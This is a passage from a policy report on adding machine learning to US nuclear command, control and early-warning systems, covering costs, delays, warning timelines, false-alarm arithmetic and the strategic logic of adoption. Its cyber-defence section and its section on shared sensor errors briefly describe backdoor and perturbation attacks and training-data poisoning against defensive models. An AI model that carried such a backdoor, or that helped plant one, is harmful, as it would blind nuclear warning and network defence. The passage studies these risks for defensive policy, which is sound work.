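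As the table shows, the E-130J will take over only the submarine mission, so the Air Force still needs another way to control land-based missiles from the air. It announced a meeting with manufacturers about this in December 2025, and Congress has restricted some of the service's funds until it submits a plan.

The age of the systems is a rather weak argument for adopting machine learning. Machine learning is probably most useful for analyzing warning data, but the warning satellites are among the newest equipment in the system. The aircraft are among the oldest, but worn-out airframes are not a reason to add machine learning.

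### What $154 billion pays for

CBO expects plans for nuclear command, communications and early warning to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. About half of this, $78 billion, is for early warning, with $41 billion for communications and $35 billion for command and control. The total includes $79 billion for modernisation, as well as the cost of running and maintaining the existing systems. The estimate is based on the Pentagon's plans of March 2024 and assumes that they stay on budget. CBO calculates a separate allowance for overruns, but only for nuclear forces as a whole.

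The projected ten-year cost of US nuclear command and control has more than doubled. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBO Estimates Costs of Nuclear Forces* gives $52 billion for 2015–2024, and CBO projected $58 billion for 2017–2026. The estimate had reached $94 billion by 2021, according to Arms Control Today's *Projected Cost of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Rises* (2021), and about $117 billion by 2023. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and each new estimate covers a later decade, when more programmes will have reached their expensive stages. The true growth is therefore smaller than it looks, though still large.

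Age explains only part of the planned modernisation. CBO says that its modernisation figure reflects new Space Force plans for many more warning and tracking satellites. These plans are more likely a response to vulnerability than to wear. The Congressional Research Service cites intelligence assessments that Russia and China are developing weapons to disrupt or destroy American satellites, and a handful of large satellites are easy targets. In 2024 Frank Calvelli, then the Air Force official in charge of buying space systems, described the next warning satellites as only a "bridge" to a more numerous and resilient network.

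### Late satellites and unfinished software

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has published findings on the next warning satellites that mostly concern ordinary software. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the subcontractor for the sensor payload on the first pair reports an overrun of about $340 million, which it attributes to complex software and engineering problems. Tests of the flight software found many anomalies. To avoid further delays, the company added testers and began working around the clock, seven days a week. The programme completed the first satellite in January 2026, four months late. A crowded launch schedule then delayed the launch to October 2026 at the earliest. A second pair, for polar orbits, remains on schedule for launches in 2028 and 2030.

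The Air Force estimates that Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman III, will cost $141 billion or more. CBO attributes most of the recent cost growth to the silos, the launch centres and the changeover from Minuteman, rather than to the new missile itself. GAO counts more than 600 facilities across five states that the Air Force must replace while keeping its missiles ready at all times. The first flight has slipped by about four years, to March 2028. *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Military Times, 2026) reported that after years of development, the Air Force and its contractor had still not settled the software design or a delivery schedule. Some Minuteman missiles could remain in service until 2050, eighty years after their first deployment.

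Delays this long have mixed effects on the case for machine learning. Major Pentagon programmes now take more than twelve years on average to deliver a capability, so a model that engineers chose at the start would be badly out of date on delivery. Long delays also leave more time for testing, but managers who are late and over budget have little desire to run extra tests, and they may welcome a contractor who promises that AI will write or check the missing software faster.

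According to GAO, software of every kind accounts for about $318 million, or 5 per cent, of the acquisition cost of the first pair of warning satellites. Neither CBO's totals nor GAO's entries for these satellites show how much of the money goes to machine learning.

### Why old equipment does not need machine learning

Old equipment creates several problems, and engineers can solve most of them without machine learning. The most obvious is a shortage of spare parts. GAO found that maintenance crews were already struggling to find enough engine parts for the B-52, a nuclear-capable bomber that the Air Force introduced in 1955 and expected to fly for 20 years. The remedy is a new engine. Similarly, the 1963 message system relied on floppy disks until 2019, when the Air Force replaced them with solid-state storage. This kind of digitisation replaces early computer equipment with modern equipment.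 It freed technicians from looking after disks from the 1970s and required no machine learning.

Automation does not necessarily involve machine learning either. Dumbacher and Stoutland explain that outdated equipment in the Minuteman fields had been causing missiles to switch between their main and backup power supplies when they should not have, which wore out the components. The Air Force planned a new automatic switch whose only function is to measure the incoming power and switch between supplies, following a rule that an engineer can write on a single page.

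The people who designed a system in the 1970s have retired, and General Hyten's testimony suggested that even a commander may be unable to explain why it works. This loss of expertise is a strong reason for the Air Force to rebuild the system with proper documentation. But it also counts against using a learned component in the replacement, because even the component's designers may be unable to explain its outputs.

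A new missile or submarine also has to exchange messages with the existing network, so engineers must sometimes upgrade an old terminal that they will scrap a few years later. The old and new equipment need compatible message formats and encryption, which written specifications define.

In 2016 the US defence secretary, Ashton Carter, said the choice for nuclear weapons and their delivery systems was "between replacing them or losing them" (quoted in Dumbacher 2021, *U.S. Nuclear Modernization*). This is a fair summary of the case for new equipment, but it has no bearing on whether that equipment should use machine learning. Anyone who argues that the systems need AI because they are old is relying on a further premise, usually about speed or the volume of data, and should have to defend it separately.

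### How replacement opens the door

Even so, replacement makes machine learning much easier to add. A learned classifier needs thousands of recorded examples, and modern digital sensors can store and copy their readings far more easily than the equipment they replace. In a 2025 statement to the Senate, which Hays quotes, Cotton wrote that digital engineering could help to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture".

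The Space Force's new ground system for receiving the satellites' infrared data, called FORGE, also makes it easier to add machine learning. It has an open architecture, meaning that other suppliers can add software through published interfaces. Dave Wajsgras, an executive at Raytheon, which was building FORGE, compared it to a smartphone for which universities and small companies could write applications. According to Dumbacher and Stoutland, the Pentagon planned to use machine learning in FORGE to process early-warning data quickly. GAO reports that the first pair of satellites, however, lacks a formal open architecture because engineers based it on an older design. Machine learning is therefore more likely to enter American missile warning through a software update on the ground than through the satellites.

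New equipment also produces more data. The Integrated Broadcast Service, which distributes intelligence and surveillance information to operators, is due to carry 100 million messages a day after its upgrade, or more than a thousand a second. Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, then director of the Pentagon's NC3 Enterprise Center, cited the many different sensor systems as an example of why the centre wanted machine learning, according to Inside Defense's *DOD eyes machine learning, artificial intelligence for nuclear C3 enterprise*. Durham-Ruiz presented the technology as a way to exchange information more efficiently, with no power to make decisions. Mishra and Reiner likewise expect data volumes to drive the spread of machine learning through NC3.

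This argument is better than the argument from age, but fixed rules can also discard duplicates and route messages by type, and they may be enough for most of those 100 million. Machine learning is worth its risks where people can recognise an important message but cannot write down how they do it. Planners also cause part of the data problem themselves, and so create a need for the software, when they buy many more sensors before deciding who will read their output.

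Finally, each choice lasts for decades. Dumbacher and Stoutland note that the modernised nuclear forces could remain in service until the 2080s. Officials on the polar satellite programme told GAO that changing the design after development would be costly and could cause long delays. If designers leave out spare computing power today, operators may have to do without it for thirty years. This gives designers a strong incentive to build in room for machine learning even when nobody has a definite use for it.

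Open architecture weakens that incentive, because engineers can add a model later, after testing it. GAO's general advice is similar. It found that 18 of 40 programmes on the Pentagon's rapid-acquisition route had started with immature technologies, and it recommended developing such technologies separately. NTI (2025) is more ambitious, recommending that nuclear modernization "should emphasize innovation rather than replacement" of Cold War systems and asking Congress for new ways to bring in commercial developers. This has some merit, since a copy of a 1970s network would carry over its weaknesses. But like-for-like replacement has a large practical advantage for safety, because engineers can feed the old and new systems the same inputs and investigate every difference in the outputs. They lose that comparison if they change the architecture and the method of analysis together.

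### Two percentages and where they come from

Two often-cited figures for how far machine learning has spread, or could spread, through American nuclear systems are weaker evidence than they seem.

The first comes from Dumbacher and Stoutland, who drew a sample of 46 programmes related to nuclear modernisation from the budget requests for fiscal years 2020 and 2021, supplemented by other public documents and 17 interviews. Of the 46 programmes, 41 (89 per cent) were gaining new digital components, and 11 (24 per cent) were gaining "automation or machine learning". The Navy had five of the eleven, the Air Force four and the Space Force two. The Department of Energy, which looks after the warheads, had none.

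Because of the "or", the category covers the Minuteman power switch as well as FORGE, which would use machine learning to process signs of a missile attack. The 24 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of sampled programmes with openly declared machine learning. The sample also includes bombers, submarines and bombs, and it omits many NC3 programmes because the budget does not list them separately. Dumbacher's later article gives the result as nearly a quarter of "nuclear modernization programs", which is accurate for the sample but easily mistaken for a finding about command and control.

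A budget request also doesn't guarantee that the work will be done. For example, the military sought "an automated 'Courses of Action' suite" for its nuclear planning network, software to help develop options for commanders, but it never awarded the contracts and had postponed the work by 2020. Budgets can also include work that officials are wary of. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, strongly advocated military AI but said that nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause". Dumbacher and Stoutland nevertheless found targeted roles for machine learning in the budget for that area.

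The count is now six years old and predates the large language models that armed forces have since adopted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* describes a 2025 primer by Saltini and colleagues as an analysis of the systems that make up American NC3, written for a workshop on which of them could use AI or already did. The primer helps explain what each system does, but a new count of programmes is still needed.

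The other figure, that 39 per cent of NC3 subsystems could use machine learning, goes back to *When machine learning comes to nuclear communication systems*, a short opinion article published by C4ISRNET in 2020. Analysts at the research group Technology for Global Security had identified about 99 NC3 systems from public information. They judged about 39 per cent of these to be "plausible candidates" for deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The article then applied that percentage to the highest available estimate of the total, 240 systems, and arrived at 93. With the lowest estimate it mentions, 107 systems, the result is about 42.

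This calculation assumes that the unidentified systems resemble the identified ones, which seems doubtful because the most sensitive systems are presumably the hardest to find out about. It also measures potential benefit rather than intention, and the article says that none of the planners of the next-generation network had indicated that they would use deep learning in these systems. Several of its examples concern adjusting radio frequencies and processing signals, where a mistake might garble a message but would not cause a false missile warning. The 39 per cent is best read as a rough guess about where engineers might find the technology useful.

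Both figures describe only the United States. Few other nuclear-armed governments publish budgets or audits detailed enough for a similar count, or for comparing the cost of their replacement programmes with the American $154 billion. Dumbacher and Stoutland expect other nuclear-armed states to face the same digital risks to some degree as they modernise.

### Worn-out parts against new ways in

Old equipment has a reputation for safety because hackers cannot easily reach it, and this is partly true. Hays writes that the older analogue systems had different network and supply-chain security problems, or none. Few attackers know how to program a computer from the 1970s, and they cannot remotely reach one that has no outside connection. Operators have also had decades to learn the equipment's quirks.

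But isolation does not stop parts from wearing out. The faulty power switching in the Minuteman fields is a small example. It mostly threatens positive control, because a missile without power cannot carry out a genuine order. Failures in old warning equipment can threaten negative control as well, if a broken component produces a false signal. New equipment fails less often from age and is easier to repair, but it has more connections, code and suppliers, each of which may give an attacker a way to block a real message or insert a false one.

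The Pentagon's record on closing these routes is poor. In 2018, according to Dumbacher and Stoutland, GAO reported that testers had found mission-critical weaknesses in weapons that programme officials believed to be secure. GAO said the department was "just beginning to grapple with the scale" of the problem. Security is also hard to add afterwards. The polar warning satellites will not adopt zero trust, the Pentagon's current security standard, under which a network checks every user and device, including those already inside it. The programme fixed its requirements before the standard existed, and its officials argue that strict access controls, continuous monitoring and separated networks will give similar protection, which may well be true. The other pair of satellites did better in 2025, passing four cybersecurity tests and a tabletop exercise without significant findings.

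New parts can be unreliable in more ordinary ways. While modernising the B61 nuclear bomb, engineers found that some commercial electrical components passed every test but might not last 20 to 30 years. Problems with parts such as a $5 capacitor delayed the programme by almost two years and added as much as $700 million to its cost. The engineers caught this because they knew how capacitors age, but nobody has thirty years of experience with how a machine-learning warning model behaves as missiles, sensors and weather patterns change from those in its training data.

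The changeover may be the most awkward period. CBO expects the Pentagon to operate a mix of old and new forces for a decade or more after the first deliveries. During that time, crews will depend on adapters between equipment from the 1970s and equipment from the 2030s, and the combination will have neither the isolation of the old system nor the consistent design of the new one. This is a reason to change one thing at a time. If an engineer replaces a radio link and installs a learned filter in the same month, it will be much harder to tell which caused a missing message.

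### Network defence as a reason of its own

Now that the equipment is no longer isolated, it is exposed to cyberattack, and this creates a new demand for machine learning. Congress has added to the pressure by requiring the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year and, in 2023, telling it to develop a defence based on actual threats. Dumbacher and Stoutland report that the Navy's budget documents had already described plans for a cyber defence of its part of NC3 that would use machine learning to respond faster to the most dangerous activity. Rear Admiral Danelle Barrett, who directed the Navy's cybersecurity division until 2019, wanted to automate anything that could protect its networks at "lightning speed".

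The rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026 strengthens this case. Attackers who use AI can try more methods and change them faster than defenders can write new rules. The designers of a system that must last until the 2080s can hardly assume that attackers will remain slow, although an increase in attacks on ordinary networks is not evidence that anyone has reached a nuclear command system.

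But genuine attacks on such a network should be very rare. A program that monitors 100 million messages a day and wrongly flags only one harmless message in a million will still raise about a hundred false alarms daily. Staff who investigate that many every day for a year will probably be slow to believe a real one. If the program blocks messages automatically, it will block about a hundred legitimate ones a day, and that number may rise sharply during a crisis if the traffic looks unusual.

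Attackers can also target the defensive software. The C4ISRNET article lists several attacks specific to machine learning. In a backdoor attack, somebody tampers with the model or its training data so that the model ignores any traffic carrying a particular mark. In a perturbation attack, the intruder makes small changes to the input until the model misclassifies it. Intruders can also get in through suppliers. Dumbacher cites the SolarWinds hack, in which they reached American government networks through tampered updates to commercial software. A learned defence needs regular updates to keep up with new attacks, and each update gives intruders another such opportunity.

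Some of these dangers disappear if engineers use the software before equipment enters service instead of on live traffic. Dumbacher and Stoutland describe proposals for automated tools that attack a system to find its weaknesses and to train the people who will defend it. A false alarm from such a tool wastes an engineer's time, and a missed flaw leaves the system no worse than before, provided that nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety. Live monitoring would still be necessary because no test finds every flaw, but fewer flaws would remain.

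## Calculation: what faster and better warning would gain

People who argue that old nuclear systems need AI often also claim that leaders need faster warning. Outsiders can roughly test this claim using published timelines of the steps between a missile launch and an order to retaliate. Based on these timelines, it appears that machine learning could save a few minutes at most. Reducing false alarms would probably do more for safety, but only if satellite and radar data can still be checked against each other.

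### Half an hour, step by step

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline for an attack by Russian land-based missiles. Blair was a Minuteman launch officer and later, according to the National Security Archive, a persistent and well-informed critic of keeping those missiles ready to fire immediately. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how much time software could save, and does not come from Blair.

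| Step | Minutes after launch | Possible saving from software |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the missile's exhaust | 0–1 | Less than 1 minute |
| Warning teams assess the threat and report their confidence | 1–4 | 1–2 minutes |
| Staff notify the president and connect advisers | 4–9 | Up to 1 minute |
| Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | 9–10 | Very little |
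| The president deliberates, with updates | 10–17 | This is the time to be lengthened |
| The president gives an order and proves their identity | 17–17.5 | None |
| The command centre formats and sends the order | 18–20 | Up to 1 minute |
| Crews check the order and prepare to launch | 20–22 | None, unless people stop checking |
| American missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | None |
| The first Russian warheads explode | 27–30 | – |

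By these estimates, software would save one to five minutes, and it would save five only if everything went well. The president has about seven minutes to deliberate, so even two more minutes would be a substantial gain.

Detection offers the least room for improvement. Early radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive. Satellites roughly doubled this by detecting the launch itself. Blair puts the first detection one minute after launch, so a perfect detector could add at most one minute. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) likewise conclude in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, that perfect detection would provide only "additional seconds or minutes".

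The longest step before the president begins to deliberate is the five minutes staff spend getting people on the line. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events. A better algorithm can do little to reach a defence secretary who is asleep or on a plane. Chambers and colleagues recommend training advisers in advance, keeping them connected wherever they are, and preparing a handbook for nuclear crises, none of which requires machine learning.

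Other writers give the president less time to decide than Blair does. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three minutes at best. The Nuclear Threat Initiative allows at most 18 to 28 minutes for warning, command and decision together, after subtracting the time American missiles need to launch. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing*, another study for Congress, gave a range from 20 minutes down to none. It also estimated that only five to ten minutes would remain for a decision by the middle of the attacking missiles' flight, when computers could predict where the warheads would land.

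The estimates may differ partly because some evidence arrives late. In Blair's timeline, ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating. A president who waits until minute 15 for radar confirmation has about two minutes left, which is close to Lewis's figure, though Lewis may have calculated it differently. Software can do very little about this delay, because a radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon. If software shortens the satellite assessment by two minutes, the president gets two more minutes to think, but with only satellite evidence.

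### Fifteen minutes from the sea

A missile fired from a submarine near the American coast leaves far less time. The Lexington Institute's *Non-Nuclear Missile Answers New Targeting Needs* describes a proposed submarine missile that would cover 1,500 nautical miles, or about 2,800 kilometres, in 15 minutes. This is a manufacturer's claim about a conventional weapon, so it is only a rough guide to a Russian nuclear one. The next table combines this flight time with Blair's figures for each step.

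| | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time until the first explosion | 27 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Detection and assessment | 4 | 4 |
| Notification and briefing | 6 | 6 |
| Order, transmission and crew checks | 5 | 5 |
| Launching every missile | 5 | 5 |
| **Left for deliberation** | **7** | **None (5 minutes short)** |
| Left if only the first missiles must escape | 12 | 0 |

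Even if software saved the full five minutes, a president who wanted to launch every missile would have no time to deliberate. A submarine could also shorten its missiles' flight by firing them on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that then-existing American and former Soviet missiles could attack bomber bases this way from about 2,000 kilometres, and possibly from 3,000. The flight times would be comparable to the time bombers need to escape or land-based missiles need to launch.

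But this is a greater threat to bombers and leaders than to missile silos. Gronlund and Wright found that a missile on such a path would need a manoeuvring warhead to destroy hardened targets. The CIA judged in *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) that the Soviet Union was unlikely to choose this method, and that its commanders might instead move a few submarines closer and fire on ordinary trajectories. Both assessments are decades old, and later missiles may be more capable.

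Extra warning could still save lives in a short-range attack. Chambers and colleagues observe that a few more minutes would improve a president's chance of leaving a targeted building. A president who expects to survive, or who trusts that a successor will be able to command the forces, has less reason to order a launch immediately. This may be the best argument for faster warning of such an attack, and it does not depend on the president making a nuclear decision any sooner.

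### Gliders and cruise missiles

Hypersonic gliders change the time available to respond less than their reputation suggests. A rocket accelerates the glider, which then glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compares a modelled glider, based on an American test vehicle, with ballistic missiles launched on the same rocket. Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived somewhat sooner than a missile on an ordinary trajectory but later than one on a depressed trajectory. A glider that begins at six kilometres per second loses half its speed to air resistance over 6,000 kilometres.

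Hays lists hypersonic weapons among those that might leave only minutes of warning. This is plausible for a glider launched nearby, but Tracy and Wright's model does not support it for one launched from Russia at the continental United States.

Satellites should detect these gliders too, because they are launched on large rockets and become extremely hot. Tracy and Wright calculated that even the older American warning satellites could detect the glider they modelled for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and that the newer ones could track it for almost the whole glide. Radar cannot detect a low-flying glider until it is within a few hundred kilometres, because the curve of the Earth hides it. A glider that has slowed to three kilometres per second covers 300 kilometres in 100 seconds.

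Radar can confirm a ballistic missile around the middle of its flight, but it might confirm a glider only in the last two minutes. Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders are unlikely to reduce response time meaningfully. They are right about flight time, but a president who insisted on radar confirmation would lose nearly all the time available to decide. More infrared satellites would track a glider more accurately, but they would not replace radar as an independent check, because they rely on the same physics as the satellites that raised the alarm.

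Cruise missiles are even harder to detect. Blair expects that stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired by submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. Faster assessment software would not help in that case, because there would be nothing to assess. A classifier that could distinguish cruise missiles from birds, aircraft and ground echoes might provide several minutes of warning where there would otherwise be none, a larger gain than any in the first table. But it would also have to classify a great many harmless objects, and could mistake some of them for missiles.

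### What leaders would do with the minutes

Faster software could help officers understand an attack sooner, so that they could start the conference sooner and the president could hear more advice before deciding. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, which would allow longer discussions among more people. Chambers and colleagues make a similar case for a visual display that would help a president grasp the situation quickly. At the time of their study, a president in the most urgent cases would probably have had to rely on a voice or video call, without the kind of analysis that forecasters provide for a hurricane. The Air Force was already leading development of such a display.

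Faster warning might not give the president more time to think. In Blair's timeline, the last American missile leaves its silo at minute 27, which is also when the first Russian warheads may explode. That leaves no margin for a slow crew or a failed radio link, so a military planner who gained two minutes would have a good reason to keep them as a reserve. Or the planner might use them to offer the president an option to launch earlier, before the radar reports arrived.

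The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop where participants raised a concern similar to Daryl Kimball's, that AI meant to lengthen the decision window could shorten it. They had no measurements to support this, but they sensibly recommended that officials compare AI with other ways of gaining time before adopting it.

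On the rough figures above, a rival could also cancel a two-minute gain by moving a submarine a few hundred nautical miles closer. This would put the submarine at greater risk, but it could happen within days, whereas a new warning system takes years to build.

The more a state needs to fire before an attack lands, the more an extra minute of warning is worth. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin launching at minute 35 to 40, after Russian warheads have started to explode, and bombers attack 8 to 12 hours after the first launch. Almost all of the time pressure comes from the need to launch land-based missiles before their silos are hit. Chambers and colleagues note that several US administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning for deterrence. They also argue that more survivable forces would make a decision less urgent, since the president would lose less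 by waiting.

They still want to keep the option of a prompt launch, because an attacker who knows the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive has less to gain from striking them. They also endorse a 2010 government finding that taking missiles off alert could be dangerous in a crisis, because an enemy would have a reason to attack before the missiles were ready again. These are serious arguments for keeping the option, but they do not show that the United States needs to exercise it two minutes faster. If its submarines and communications can survive an attack, the president can let the deadline pass and still retaliate. A country with few weapons, all in known locations, would gain much more from faster warning.

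The minute-by-minute timeline also describes the case that Chambers and colleagues consider least likely among those in which a president might face pressure to act quickly. They think a president is more likely to have to respond to an enemy's nuclear strike in a regional war. The pressure to respond might then last for hours or days, and the president would need to know what the strike had hit and what the enemy intended. Software that helped establish this could be more useful than a faster missile alarm, and people would have time to check its output.

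The largest gain in time might come before any launch. During the Cold War, analysts watched Soviet nuclear forces daily and knew what normal activity looked like. Chambers and colleagues write that this vigilance has since declined, and recommend paying more attention to signs that an adversary is preparing an attack. Machine learning could plausibly help spot unusual movements of missiles or submarines. A false positive would also do less harm at this stage, because it would prompt planning rather than a launch, but it could still be harmful if the resulting preparations alarmed the other side.

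### How often an alarm is real

Time to think is more useful if the warning is reliable, but a warning of a very rare event can be unreliable even when the sensors are good. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that the warning system detects every attack but produces one serious false alarm a year. Over 1,000 years, there would be on average one real alarm and 1,000 false ones, so any given alarm has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real.

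If *r* is the expected number of real alarms a year and *f* the number of false ones, the chance that an alarm is real is *r* / (*r* + *f*). Suppose a new classifier cuts *f* from 1 to 0.1 without missing any attacks. The chance that an alarm is real rises to about 1 per cent. Leaders would face a serious false alarm once in ten years instead of every year, which is a great improvement. But about 99 out of 100 alarms would still be false, so an officer who treated an alarm as proof of an attack would nearly always be wrong.

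According to Chambers and colleagues, analysts also consider the international situation when they assess an alarm. This amounts to adjusting the chance of attack. Suppose that chance is 1 in 100 during one week of a severe crisis, while false alarms continue at the rate of one a year. An alarm that week has about a 34 per cent chance of being real. The crisis makes the alarm much more believable without any improvement in the sensors, but it would still be false about two times in three.

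The crisis itself might also cause more false alarms, as opponents move their forces and test their equipment. Machine learning could make this worse if one model both assessed the sensor data and summarised the intelligence. A mistaken summary would make officers think an attack was more likely, so they would find a false sensor alarm more convincing. They would treat the two as separate evidence, although the same flaw might have produced both.

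### Missed attacks and false alarms

Lowering a warning program's alarm threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, sometimes steeply. Suppose, again for illustration, that harmless events have an average score of 0 and missiles an average of 4, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 3, the program misses 16 missiles in 100 and raises about 13 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless events. Lowering the threshold to 2 doesn't make the program any better at telling missiles from harmless events. It reduces the misses to 2 in 100 but increases the false alarms to about 230 for every 10,000 harmless events.

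A better classifier moves the two curves further apart. If retraining raises the average missile score to 5 and operators choose a threshold of 3.5, the program raises about 2 false alarms per 10,000 harmless events and misses 7 missiles in 100. Both error rates are lower than at the original setting. When a contractor reports that new software detects more missiles, the first question is whether false alarms also rose.

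Operators can also use the improvement to get warnings sooner. A satellite collects more data the longer it observes a rocket, so a judgment after 30 seconds is usually less certain than one after 90. A better classifier could reach the old level of certainty sooner, or a higher level in the same time, but operators cannot get the full benefit of both. A command that adopts machine learning to gain decision time may therefore have about as many false alarms as before.

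Chambers and colleagues suggest that the United States could use the improvement mainly to reduce false alarms, because a little more warning time has such limited value outside an attack on the leadership. This seems right for a country with survivable submarines. A large missile attack would also be hard to overlook, since a program that missed 7 launches in 100 would still detect most of a salvo of several hundred. A miss would matter much more if the attack involved a single missile or a few stealthy ones.

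Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would reject false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also suggests comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and looking for patterns that reveal a faulty sensor. Detecting faulty sensors is probably the safest of these uses, because an engineer can test the sensor. For all three, engineers can train the software on ordinary launches and known malfunctions, but they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack.

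### When two sensors share one model

A second sensor can reduce false alarms far more than a better classifier can. If the system with one false alarm a year gained a sensor that confirmed every real attack and, independently, 1 in 100 false alarms, leaders would expect a confirmed false alarm once a century. A confirmed alarm would have about a 9 per cent chance of being real, or about 98 per cent in the severe crisis described above.

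Now suppose that a single model interprets the data from both sensors, and that half of its false alarms from the first sensor come from errors it repeats with the second. It confirms all of those alarms, and still only 1 in 100 of the rest. The yearly number of confirmed false alarms is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.505, or about one every two years. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real falls to about 0.2 per cent, hardly better than with one sensor.

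| Illustrative system | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 0.1% |
| One sensor, ten times fewer false alarms | 0.1 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.01 | 9% |
| Two sensors that share half their errors | 0.505 | 0.2% |
| Shared errors, but ten times fewer initial false alarms | 0.05 | 2% |
| Two independent sensors and ten times fewer initial false alarms | 0.001 | 50% |

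Advocates of data fusion expect the opposite. Saltini and colleagues assume that AI will combine warning data to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster, and Hays expects fewer false alarms from an AI-coordinated sensor network. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

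Fusion can work as its advocates expect. A model that receives both feeds can reject a bright infrared source if the radar finds nothing where a missile should be. It can also recognise an attack from two weak signals that separate programs would each ignore. This matters because a rule that requires two sensors to agree misses any attack that only one detects. If each sensor independently detects 95 per cent of attacks, the rule will catch only about 90 per cent.

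The table shows how far fusion must reduce false alarms to make up for the sensors' loss of independence. If the sensors share half their errors, the model would have to cut the initial false alarms about fiftyfold to match two independent sensors. If it cuts them tenfold, it does better than independent sensors only when the fused sensors share less than about 9 per cent of their errors. The real percentages are unknown, so the table does not prove that fusion is dangerous. But a buyer needs to know what share of their errors the sensors have in common, as well as how far false alarms fell.

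Learned models may also weaken a traditional reason for trusting sensors that agree. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that electronic systems tend to make random errors, which rarely match, while people make highly structured ones. But a model trained on simulated attacks has learned what a plausible attack looks like, so its mistakes may resemble one. An adversary could also cause such mistakes by tampering with the training data.

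Keeping two separate models would only partly solve the problem. If one contractor trains both on the same simulations, they may fail on the same unfamiliar event. The models would be more independent if different teams built them from different data and neither model received the other's output before reporting. Hays also writes that fusion software must preserve the corroborating indications from independent sensors, and Chambers and colleagues recommend continuing to use several independent sources. Officers could still look at a fused picture, as long as nobody counted it as confirmation.

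This arrangement gives up some speed because officers have to wait for the slower sensor. The wait would be longest for a hypersonic glider, which a radar might not detect until the last two minutes. Commanders would then be under great pressure to accept a high-confidence fused assessment in place of the missing radar report, even if the model had only infrared data.

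## Strategic theory: why rivals push one another to adopt

This report has so far considered the timelines and error rates of each state's warning system separately, but governments watch their rivals when deciding what to install. International relations theorists call the resulting problem a security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, other states become less secure and respond by protecting themselves too, and all of them can end up worse off even if none wanted to attack. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) traces the dilemma to international anarchy, meaning that no authority above the states can enforce their promises.

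### Two versions of the dilemma

Suppose states A and B each either adopt machine learning in their nuclear systems or hold back. The table scores each outcome for A and then for B. Higher scores are better, and their order matters more than their size. The first set of scores comes from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which applies it to a race to build AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. The second set swaps the 3s and 4s.

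| A's choice | B's choice | Adopting always pays | Shared restraint is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Adopt | Hold back | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Hold back | Adopt | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Adopt | Adopt | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the first version, a prisoner's dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by adopting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both adopt and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint. In the second version, a stag hunt, A does best to hold back if B does too. Neither state wants an advantage, but each fears being the only one without the technology.

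Trusting B can lead A to hold back only in the second version. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to A on average, while adopting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. A should hold back if *p* is more than two-thirds, so an inspection that raised A's estimate from 50 to 90 per cent would change its decision. In the first version, holding back is worth 3*p* and adopting is worth 2*p* + 2, which is larger even when A is certain that B will hold back. An inspection that confirmed B's restraint would therefore not lead A to hold back, because A would learn only that it could safely take advantage of B.

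In the first version, states will hold back only if somebody changes the scores. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which provides information about compliance, from enforcement, which lowers the payoff from cheating. If sanctions took 1.5 points from any state that adopted, a state would score 2.5 for adopting alone and 0.5 for adopting alongside its rival. The first version would then have the same structure as the second, and inspections would start to matter. It is hard to see who could impose sanctions of that size on the United States, Russia or China.

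In the first version, restraint is a little more plausible if the states face the choice repeatedly. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) describes how reciprocity can lead to cooperation in repeated games. Suppose each state holds back until it detects the other adopting, and then adopts for good. If detection takes a year, restraint is the better choice for any state that values each year at least half as much as the one before. If detection takes five years, the state must value each year at least about 87 per cent as much as the one before.

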